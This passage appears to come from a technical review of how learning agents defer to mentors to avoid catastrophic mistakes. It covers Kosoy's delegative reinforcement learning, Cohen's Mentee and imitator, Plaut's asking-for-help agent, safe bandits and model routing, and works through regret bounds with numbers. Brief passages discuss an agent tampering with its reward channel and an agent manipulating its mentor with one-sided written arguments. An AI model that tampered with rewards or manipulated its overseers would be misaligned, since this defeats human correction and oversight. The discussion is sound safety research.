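where $n = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the agent's horizon in steps, $C$ is a constant, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, and $\bar t$ is roughly the most reward that a recoverable mistake can cost, averaged over the hypotheses.

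The first term covers runs in which the agent discards the truth. The second arises because each interval may end in a worse state than the optimal policy would have reached. The check keeps the agent out of traps, so this adds only about $\bar t$ per interval. The third is the usual regret from learning from rewards by Thompson sampling.

The fourth term accounts for deferrals. The proof conservatively counts each deferral as losing a whole interval's reward. It also compares the agent with one that always draws the true hypothesis. The real agent may draw it with probability only $\eta$, which adds another factor of $1/\eta$.

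Longer intervals reduce the second term but increase the last two. A higher $\eta$ increases the first term and reduces the last two. Kosoy balances them by making $\eta$ proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $T$ proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For every hypothesis on the list, and not just on average, the regret is then at most

$$C\Big(N^6\,\ln N\,\Big(\frac1\epsilon+|\mathcal A|\Big)(\bar t+1)(1-\gamma)\Big)^{1/4}$$

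The total reward the agent loses grows as $n^{3/4}$, so the share it loses approaches zero as the horizon grows. The number of deferrals grows as $n^{1/4}$. The designer must know the horizon in advance because $\eta$ and $T$ depend on it.

### What the bound comes to in numbers

With a discount factor of $1-10^{-8}$, the horizon is 100 million steps, or about three years at one step per second. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar t = 1$. Kosoy doesn't give a value for $C$, but if it is 1, the bound on regret is 0.86, so the agent could lose most of what the best policy would earn.

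The settings behind this figure are $\eta = 0.0086$ and $T = 23$. With these, the four terms of the bound on *average* regret, again with $C = 1$, are:

| Source of the loss | Size |
|---|---|
| Discarding the true hypothesis | 0.086 |
| Ending intervals in a worse state | 0.043 |
| Learning from rewards | 0.008 |
| Deferring | 0.085 |
| Total | 0.22 |

The corresponding bound on the chance of more than $K$ deferrals is $0.86 + 38{,}100/K$, which is below 1 only when $K$ is above about 276,000. The growth rate $n^{1/4}$ alone would suggest only 100 deferrals.

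So the rates are informative, but the constants are not. Lowering the bound on regret from 0.86 to 0.1 would take a horizon about 5,500 times as long. The number of hypotheses matters even more. With two hypotheses instead of ten, the bound is 0.057, and with twenty it is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

The intermediate results are more encouraging because they contain no unknown constant. With the same settings, unless the agent discards the true hypothesis, it defers at most about 7,000 times, averaged over the hypotheses. Those deferrals take less than two hours of the mentor's time in three years.

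The chance of discarding the truth is at most about 8%, which is far too high if a trap means someone's death. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.0001 would reduce this bound to 0.09% and raise the limit on deferrals to about 606,000, still only 0.6% of the steps within the horizon. It would also make the regret bound useless, because the last term contains $1/\eta^2$. But this factor comes from the loose steps in the proof. A designer who cared most about safety might reasonably choose the lower value.

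### Where would a sane mentor come from?

Shah (2019), in his newsletter issue *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, called both conditions unrealistic for a human mentor. Kosoy doesn't dispute this. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she says she makes whatever simplifying assumptions she needs, as long as some of the core difficulty remains, and relaxes them once she has a solution.

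Her forum posts show this happening. In the first version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), only the mentor sees the reward, so the mentor must take better actions more often for the agent to infer what is valuable. In an example from the comments, one action is a trap, one gives a reward of 0 and one gives a reward of 1. The agent watches the mentor for a while and then always takes the action the mentor chose most often. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the mentor has to prefer the action that gives 1 to the action that gives 0 by only about 1%, which the agent can detect in about 10,000 deferrals. But the mentor's chance of choosing the trap has to be below about $e^{-10{,}000}$.

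Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, then let the agent see the reward, which allowed her to require only that the advisor be sane, but the regret rose from order $n^{2/3}$ to $n^{3/4}$. In a comment on the paper, Michael Cohen suspected that the result covers only environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, which would exclude traps. This looks like a misreading, because the proof leaves out only the states that the agent can't reach from the start, and the agent can reach a trap.

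The weaker condition works in MDPs but not in every environment. In *Why DRL doesn't work for arbitrary environments* (2017), Kosoy gives two hypotheses that no agent can learn to handle if its mentor is merely sane, because after one particular action it is too late to do anything. She suggests also requiring the mentor to avoid small losses far in the future, but thinks this may be too strict.

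Sanity is also too strong a requirement if people want the agent's help against a danger they can't handle themselves, because a sane mentor can already avoid every avoidable catastrophe. In *New paper* (2019), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which funded the work, mentions a variant in which the agent can prevent some catastrophes that the mentor could not prevent alone.

Another difficulty is that the mentor has to be sane in *every* state, including those that only the agent's actions could bring about. Shah gave the example of an agent that builds a complicated gadget, which the mentor doesn't recognize as a self-replicating robot. Kosoy replied that a mentor wouldn't build something they didn't understand, so the agent couldn't either.

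To keep this from being too restrictive, Kosoy imagines a mentor who writes down the reasoning for any complicated plan before acting on it. The agent would then have to write an explanation that the mentor could have written. She concedes that this isn't enough to prevent manipulation, because the agent could write down every argument for its plan and none against it.

### Are traps the right thing to worry about?

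Shah also doubted that traps deserve so much attention. He thought it extremely unlikely that an AI system would cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and worried more about a system that does so intentionally. Kosoy replied that most intentional catastrophes can also be seen as the result of ignorance.

In the first, an agent tampers with the channel that delivers its reward. Kosoy calls the resulting state corrupt, because the reward no longer reflects what people want, and the mentor's advice may be unreliable too. The designer can write every hypothesis so that corrupt states give zero reward forever. Tampering is then an ordinary trap, and the only thing the agent doesn't know is which actions lead to it. The check keeps the agent away from those actions, as long as the mentor never causes corruption.

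The second example is a malign hypothesis, which predicts everything correctly until some critical moment and then makes false predictions that would lead the agent to take a disastrous action. The mentor would never take that action under the true hypothesis, so the agent defers. The mentor's choice is then evidence against the malign hypothesis.

This second reply works only if the true environment is still on the list. Kosoy expects a realistic list to resemble a prior over all computable environments. The regret bound grows roughly as $N^{3/2}$, so it guarantees nothing for a list of that size. Her 2017 post covers infinite lists but doesn't give the speed at which the agent learns.

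Shah thought that getting the right hypotheses might be the main difficulty. Kosoy answered that any highly capable system needs a rich prior anyway and would already model people, so modeling the mentor adds little. Shah wasn't convinced, because he expected such a prior to contain many more hypotheses for capable behavior than for behavior that is both capable and safe.

He also asked whether the method offers any safety beyond having a person review every action. Kosoy agreed that the current version is more or less a less demanding form of that review. That seems right, since the agent takes only actions that the mentor might have taken. It can still earn much more than the mentor, as in the drug example, because it always takes the best of those actions once it has identified it.

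### Falling back on a baseline

A hospital may not always have an expert available, but it usually has a standard treatment with a known success rate. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) adapts Thompson sampling to use such a baseline in place of a mentor. In every round, the expected reward of the agent's action must be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's. If the standard treatment works half the time and $\alpha = 0.2$, every patient must get a treatment that works at least 40% of the time.

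In each round of a linear bandit, the agent estimates the unknown weights from its data and finds a region that very probably contains them. It considers only actions that meet the requirement for *every* set of weights in that region. It then draws weights at random around its estimate and picks the action among these that is best under the draw. The agent uses the baseline if no action qualifies or if it doesn't yet have enough data about all the weights.

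Repeating exactly the same baseline action would teach the agent about only one combination of weights. The agent therefore plays

$$(1-\rho)\,x_b + \rho\,\zeta$$

where $x_b$ is the baseline action, $\zeta$ is a random direction, and $\rho$ is small enough that the result always meets the requirement. Each such play gives some information about all the weights. The amount of data that the agent needs before it can leave the baseline grows only as $\ln T$ over $T$ rounds, so the number of baseline plays does too. An earlier algorithm by Khezeli and Bitar had a limit of order $\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 14 plays against 1,000.

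The regret is of order $\sqrt T\,(\ln T)^{3/2}$, the same as the guarantee for linear Thompson sampling without a safety requirement. If the agent doesn't know the baseline's expected reward in advance, the main term in the upper bound on the number of baseline plays rises by a factor of about $(2-\alpha)^2$, or 3.24 when $\alpha = 0.2$.

The constants are a problem here too. The upper bound on the number of baseline plays grows as $1/\alpha^4$, so halving the permitted loss $\alpha$ can multiply it by 16. In one simulation with two unknown weights, the baseline had an expected reward of 0.5 and the requirement was 0.4. The agent's expected reward started at about 0.475, rose within the first 3,000 rounds, and never fell below 0.4. But with these numbers, the condition about having enough data would keep the agent on the baseline for more than 30,000 rounds, so the simulated agent presumably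 used a less strict condition.

Sometimes the danger is separate from the reward, as with a drug's toxicity. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that has to keep a second weighted sum below a known limit and gets a noisy measurement of that sum after each action. The agent has no baseline policy. It starts from actions that are certain to be safe, such as giving no drug, and the set of actions it knows to be safe grows as measurements come in.

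At first that set may not include the best action, so ordinary draws would be optimistic too rarely. The agent widens the distribution it draws from, multiplying its spread by $1 + 2LS/C$, where $C$ is the safety limit and $L$ and $S$ are the largest possible sizes of the actions and the weights. A stricter limit requires wider draws. The regret is still of the same order as without the limit.

Both bandit methods limit only an action's *average* effect in the current round. A treatment that works 40% of the time would meet the first requirement even if it permanently harmed some of the patients it failed to cure. The bandit model has no states, so it can't represent a mistake that makes every later choice worse.

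## How do other rules for asking compare?

The pessimistic agent randomly samples a mentor from its beliefs and defers if that mentor would earn enough more than the agent's own cautious plan. Other rules, some of which need no posterior, have the agent ask when it expects to learn a lot, when its remaining hypotheses disagree, or when it doesn't recognize the situation.

### Asking in order to learn

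Cohen and colleagues, who proved that asymptotically optimal agents must try everything, designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploration to a mentor. Mentee has beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy. Its chance of deferring depends on how much it expects those beliefs to change:

$$\beta = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{m(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta V_m}{m}\Big\}$$

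Here $V_m$ is the information Mentee expects to gain if the mentor acts for the next $m$ steps, and the designer chooses the constant $\eta$. The weights $1/(m(m+1))$ add up to 1. The full formula averages each minimum over the last $m$ steps, so Mentee stays fairly likely to defer partway through a useful demonstration.

Cohen and colleagues proved that Mentee's chance of deferring goes to zero. Its prior has finite entropy, so Mentee can gain only a limited amount of information, and it would exceed that limit if its chance of deferring stayed above some fixed level. By the time it rarely defers, Mentee can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor.

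The pessimistic agent has the same two guarantees, but it decides when to ask by comparing values, so it doesn't ask about facts that can't affect reward. Mentee, by contrast, may defer just to learn which of two equally good painkillers a doctor prefers.

Long demonstrations are a problem for both agents. Suppose a demonstration teaches Mentee nothing until its tenth step. At first only the terms with $m \ge 10$ count, and their weights add up to 1/10, so Mentee defers with probability at most 1/10. The limit rises to 1/9 after one step of the demonstration, 1/8 after two, and so on. The chance of completing the demonstration is therefore at most $1/10!$, or about one in 3.6 million.

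The agents differ most in what they do when they don't defer. Mentee maximizes expected reward, with no extra caution. In the example of the patient, the usual drug gives 0.4 a day, one of two new drugs gives 0.9, and the other destroys the liver. If Mentee has no idea which new drug is which, each is worth 0.45 a day on average, so Mentee gives one of them as soon as it acts for itself, and half the time this kills the patient. Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee is safe only in its exploration, and that it could still cause a disaster by generalizing badly.

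Mentee, the agent that beat Thompson sampling in the grid of traps, also did better than its own mentor. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random, so it was safe but not very good. Mentee deferred on 6.7% of steps, averaged over 20 runs.

Cohen and colleagues think having a person block dangerous actions is a better solution than Mentee if the person can recognize and block them in time. But a person may avoid some dangerous plans only because they would never think of them, and might not recognize the danger if an agent started to carry one out.

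### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, dropped rewards altogether. Their agent only tries to act as a demonstrator would. It has a list of policies the demonstrator might be following, and it updates its beliefs about them whenever the demonstrator acts. It takes seriously every policy whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that policy and all the more probable ones. If $\Pi_\alpha$ is this set, then

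$$P(\text{take action } a) = \min_{\pi\in\Pi_\alpha}\pi(a \mid \text{history}), \qquad P(\text{ask}) = 1-\sum_a \min_{\pi\in\Pi_\alpha}\pi(a \mid \text{history})$$

Suppose two policies are left. A doctor following the first gives drug A to 60% of patients like this one and drug B to 40%, while a doctor following the second splits them evenly. The imitator gives A 50% of the time and B 40% of the time, and asks the other 10%. If the policies agreed exactly, it would never ask.

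The test case is an imaginary travel agency with three clients. Each restaurant recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features. For each client, the demonstrator says yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible policies. A client leaves if the recommendations become a hundred times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the right one. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Three in eight steps call for a recommendation, so it asked for help with about 4% of recommendations.

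Cohen and colleagues proved that the true policy stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior probability. If all the travel agency policies start out equally likely, the chance of ever losing the true one is at most about five in a billion, because $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$. They also proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\theta_t^3 \;\le\; |\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

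where $\theta_t$ is the chance of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The imitator may ask infinitely often, but its requests must become rarer. For the travel agency, the right side is about $2\times10^{50}$, so the theorem says nothing useful about a run in which the imitator asked 487 times.

The safety guarantee has a similar weakness. As long as the true policy is in the set, the imitator's chance of taking an action on its own is never higher than the demonstrator's. Asking adds at most $\theta_t$ times the demonstrator's chance, so at each step every action is at most $1+\theta_t$ times as likely as under the demonstrator. Anything the demonstrator would never do remains impossible, but over a long run the factors of $1+\theta_t$ can multiply to a huge number. With the travel agency's settings, the paper's general bound keeps the probability of a bad event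 below 1% only if the demonstrator's chance of causing it is below about $e^{-3\times 10^{20}}$.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use a posterior, because computing one over realistic hypotheses is often infeasible. In each round, the agent sees a situation described by $n$ numbers, then acts or asks the mentor. Every action carries some chance of catastrophe. The agent never observes these chances and learns only from the mentor's answers. Regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all $T$ rounds without a catastrophe, minus the agent's.

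In place of a prior, they assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\|$$

The advice for situation $x'$ is therefore almost as safe in $x$ if the two are close together.

This isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case regret goes to 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

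To see why, suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes each patient, and there are two drugs. Divide the range into 10,000 narrow bands, and let the right drug in each band be unrelated to the right drug in any other. With $L = 1$, the wrong drug has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average. An agent that asks about 1,000 of a million patients learns the right drug in at most a tenth of the bands. It has to guess in the rest, so it gives the wrong drug about 450,000 times. This causes about 11 catastrophes on average, and the agent avoids them all with probability $e^{-11.25}$, or about one in 77,000. An agent that asked more often could cover all 10,000 bands, but the proof uses more bands for such an agent.

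The mentor in this example follows no pattern that the agent could learn. Real mentors are usually more predictable. A surgeon might operate whenever a tumor is larger than some cutoff, and the agent can roughly locate that cutoff from a few answers. The VC dimension is a standard measure of how hard a set of policies is to learn. It is the largest number of situations for which the set includes a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. Cutoff rules have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff makes the surgeon operate on the smaller of two tumors but not the larger.

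If the mentor's policy comes from a known set with finite VC dimension, and the situations come from distributions that are not too concentrated, both the regret and the share of rounds with a question go to zero as $T$ grows. The same holds for situations chosen by an adversary if the set has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure. The algorithm works as follows:

1. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor as a random check, and lower the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
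2. Otherwise, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights.
3. Ask if the mentor has not recommended the proposed action in any similar enough situation. Otherwise, take the action.

The second step resembles Thompson sampling, although the weights aren't posterior probabilities. The random checks keep the number of wrong actions low, and the familiarity test limits the harm from each one. With $n = 1$ and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent takes about 100 wrong actions. Each has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total added risk is at most about 1%. The agent asks in about 100,000 rounds, nearly all of them random checks.

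Both assumptions matter. If advice didn't carry over at all, a single wrong action could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues proved that no agent could avoid every wrong action while asking few enough questions, even if the set of policies is learnable.

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues showed that the same approach can do this. They bounded the total probability that the agent's mistakes lead it to states the mentor would not have reached. Even if such a mistake loses all the remaining reward, the expected loss is at most about $T$ times that probability. The result allows infinitely many states, whereas Kosoy's delegative agent needs a finite number. But Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward with a mediocre mentor, while Plaut's agent only approaches the mentor's reward.

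The drawback is that the agent asks a great many questions. Both the regret and the number of questions are of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors. For $n = 1$, that is about 32,000 questions in a million rounds. For $n = 10$, it is about 534,000, and the share of rounds with a question would fall to 1% only after $10^{44}$ rounds. The number is so large because the agent has to cover a ten-dimensional space with examples, which it gets only by asking. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving it a set of recorded examples at the start. The agent must also measure exactly how similar two situations are, but reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem in machine learning.

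| Agent | When it asks | Main assumptions | What the proofs show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | a sampled mentor beats its cautious plan by a random margin | true world and mentor on its lists | matches the mentor in the end; probably never the first to cause a given disaster |
| Delegative agent | the mentor might never take the planned action | finite list; sane mentor | nearly optimal reward over a long horizon |
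| Mentee | at random, more often if it expects to learn more | true world and mentor on its lists | matches the mentor in the end |
| Imitator | at random, more often if plausible policies disagree more | demonstrator on its list | comes to act like the demonstrator |
| Agent with a familiarity test | unfamiliar situations and random checks | learnable mentor; advice carries over | almost as safe as the mentor; in MDPs, almost as much reward |

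### Learning beside an expert

Sometimes an agent can watch an expert but can't defer to one. Jarne Ornia and colleagues studied a Thompson sampling agent that works alongside an expert who always takes the best action. The agent sees the expert's results but not the actions that produced them.

If the agent gets a set of results $D$ before it starts, its Bayesian regret is at most

$$C\sqrt{T\,\big(H(A^*) - I(A^*;D)\big)}$$

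In the earlier example with ten arms and 10,000 rounds, 1.5 nats of information from the expert would lower the bound from 339 to about 200.

In a second version, the agent still acts in every round but can learn from only one result, its own or the expert's. Its reward in that round is the same either way, so it picks the result that it expects to give more information about which action is best.

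Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the first, treatment A cures 90% of patients and B cures 50%. In the second, A cures 50% and B cures 60%. The expert's patients recover 90% of the time in the first world and 60% in the second, so seeing one of them treated provides about 0.063 nats of information about which world is the real one. Treating a patient itself gives the agent 0.102 nats if it uses A but only 0.005 if it uses B. Thompson sampling uses each treatment half the time, for an average of 0.053, so the agent should learn from the expert.

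An expert can also provide no useful information. If the agent doesn't know which treatment is better, but the better one cures 75% of patients in both worlds, the expert's patients recover equally often in both. The agent therefore learns nothing about which treatment to give by watching them.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues simulated 500 possible bandits with 50 actions each. When the best action had the same distribution of results in every bandit, an agent that learned only from the expert never improved, while the information rule ignored the expert. When the bandits differed at random, 2,000 expert results in advance nearly eliminated regret. Choosing between the sources in each round reduced regret by 8% and 12% compared with the two agents that always used the same source. When the best action in the true bandit always gave the same result, choosing between the sources reduced regret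 after 500 rounds by 99% compared with ordinary Thompson sampling.

All this depends on the expert being good. An agent that wrongly assumes the expert always takes the best action may settle on a false hypothesis that fits the results better than the truth does. If the expert makes only occasional random mistakes, the agent usually still learns the truth, though more slowly. If an adversary selects enough of the results to mislead the agent, it becomes confident in a false hypothesis and its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

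To guard against a bad expert, the agent can treat the expert's policy as another unknown and learn about it from the same results. In a test where the expert took a random action half the time, an agent that trusted the expert kept losing reward, while an agent that modeled the expert learned to rely on its own data. This method assumes that the expert's policy never changes and that the expert can't invent results.

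### Choosing whom to hand over to

An agent often has several possible helpers and doesn't know how good any of them is. Choosing among them is a bandit problem in which each arm is another agent or model. Research on *learning to defer* covers systems that decide, case by case, whether to answer or pass the case to an expert. In the online version, the system typically learns only how well the chosen expert did.

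*CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) tested Thompson sampling for deciding when one agent in a team should hand a task to another. Each agent keeps a beta posterior for every other agent's success rate on each type of task, such as hard coding tasks with several dependent steps. Qiao's own rule scores an agent by its posterior mean minus half a standard deviation, and an agent hands a task over only if another's score exceeds its own by more than 0.05.

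One simulation used a type of task that nobody had seen before. The specialists would succeed 35% of the time and a generalist 40%, so the generalist should have kept every task. The results are averages over 30 runs of 200 tasks:

| Rule | Unfamiliar tasks sent to the wrong agent |
|---|---|
| One success rate per skill, ignoring task type | 100% |
| Highest posterior mean for the task type | 13.6% |
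| Thompson sampling | 4.5% |
| Qiao's cautious score | 0% |

With 20 agents, Thompson sampling's error rate rose to 12.8%, while the cautious rule's stayed below 1.5%. Qiao concludes that the cautious rule is more robust.

This test favors cautious rules, however, because the untested agents really are worse. Each of Thompson sampling's mistakes also lowered the chance of success by only five percentage points, so a 4.5% error rate loses about two successes per thousand tasks. In another test, where two agents had opposite strengths on easy and hard tasks and both had track records, Thompson sampling misrouted 0.9% of the hard tasks and Qiao's rule misrouted 0.7%.

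The cautious rule may never try an untested agent that is actually better. With a uniform prior, an untested agent scores $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.289$, or about 0.36. A generalist with a long record of 40% success would therefore keep every task, even if the untested agent would succeed 90% of the time. Qiao's paper states that the rule's regret grows only logarithmically, citing standard bandit theory. But the logarithmic bounds it relies on are for rules that add a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB does, whereas this rule subtracts a penalty. Its regret can grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

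Qiao's system avoids this in some cases because its priors come from the agents' own claims. An agent that claims a 90% success rate scores 0.81 if its claim is given the weight of two observations, and it gets its first tasks immediately. Whether an untested agent gets a chance therefore depends on how high a success rate it claims.

The full system also did well on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools. It answered 44.2% correctly with agents based on GPT-4o, compared with 38.1% for a system that ignored the type of task. Qiao did not include Thompson sampling in that comparison, so it doesn't show whether sampling works better than a cautious rule.

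### Routing questions between models

A router sends each question to one of several AI models. Tekin and Liu (2026), in *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning*, built one for questions about images. They argue that plain Thompson sampling isn't enough because it ignores the content of the question. A version with linear rewards uses the content but fails when the questions change. A neural network trained only on rewards can settle too early on a model that answered a few questions correctly by luck.

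Their system combines the last of these with sampling. For each category of question, it keeps a Dirichlet distribution over which model to prefer. It draws a set of preferences $\tilde p$ from this distribution and trains the network to earn reward without moving too far from the draw. For a single question, the ideal probability of choosing model $k$ would be

$$\pi^*(k) \propto \tilde p_k\, e^{r(k)/\beta}$$

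where $r(k)$ is 1 for a right answer and −0.1 for a wrong one. If $\beta$ were 1, a model that answers correctly would get about three times as much weight, relative to its sampled preference, as one that doesn't. The random draws keep the network from committing too early.

The Dirichlet distribution is not a true posterior over success rates. A model gains a point for each right answer and loses some for each wrong one, but Tekin and Liu don't divide its score by how often the system consulted it. A model that got all ten of its questions right can therefore rank below one that answered a hundred with some mistakes. This favors models that the router already uses.

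A second trained model then reads the chosen model's answer and reasoning, and either gives a final answer or consults another model. The complete system beat 11 individual models by up to 5.36% and five other methods of combining models by up to 3%, at an eighth of the cost. These figures don't isolate how much the sampling contributed.

### When to ask at random

Thompson sampling and standard UCB try uncertain options, while a cautious rule avoids them, so which rule does better depends on whether the uncertain option turns out to be the better one. Suppose a generalist is known to succeed 40% of the time and a new specialist succeeds either 35% or 45% of the time. If the specialist is worse, then by the Lai-Robbins formula Thompson sampling will try it about 2,600 times in a million tasks, which loses about 130 successes. Standard UCB would try it about 11,000 times and lose about 550.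 A cautious rule that never tries the specialist loses nothing. But if the specialist is better, the cautious rule loses 50,000 successes, while the other two soon learn to use the specialist. Random trials are clearly worth it when failures do little harm and many tasks are left. If each failure could kill someone, as in surgery, 2,600 trials of an unproven specialist are not acceptable.

With a trusted mentor, handing over is the safe choice, and a needless request only wastes the mentor's time. Some randomness in asking is useful because it keeps the agent from stopping its requests too soon. Caution matters more when the agent acts on its own. Mentee asks sensibly but lacks this caution when it acts, so it risks damaging the patient's liver.
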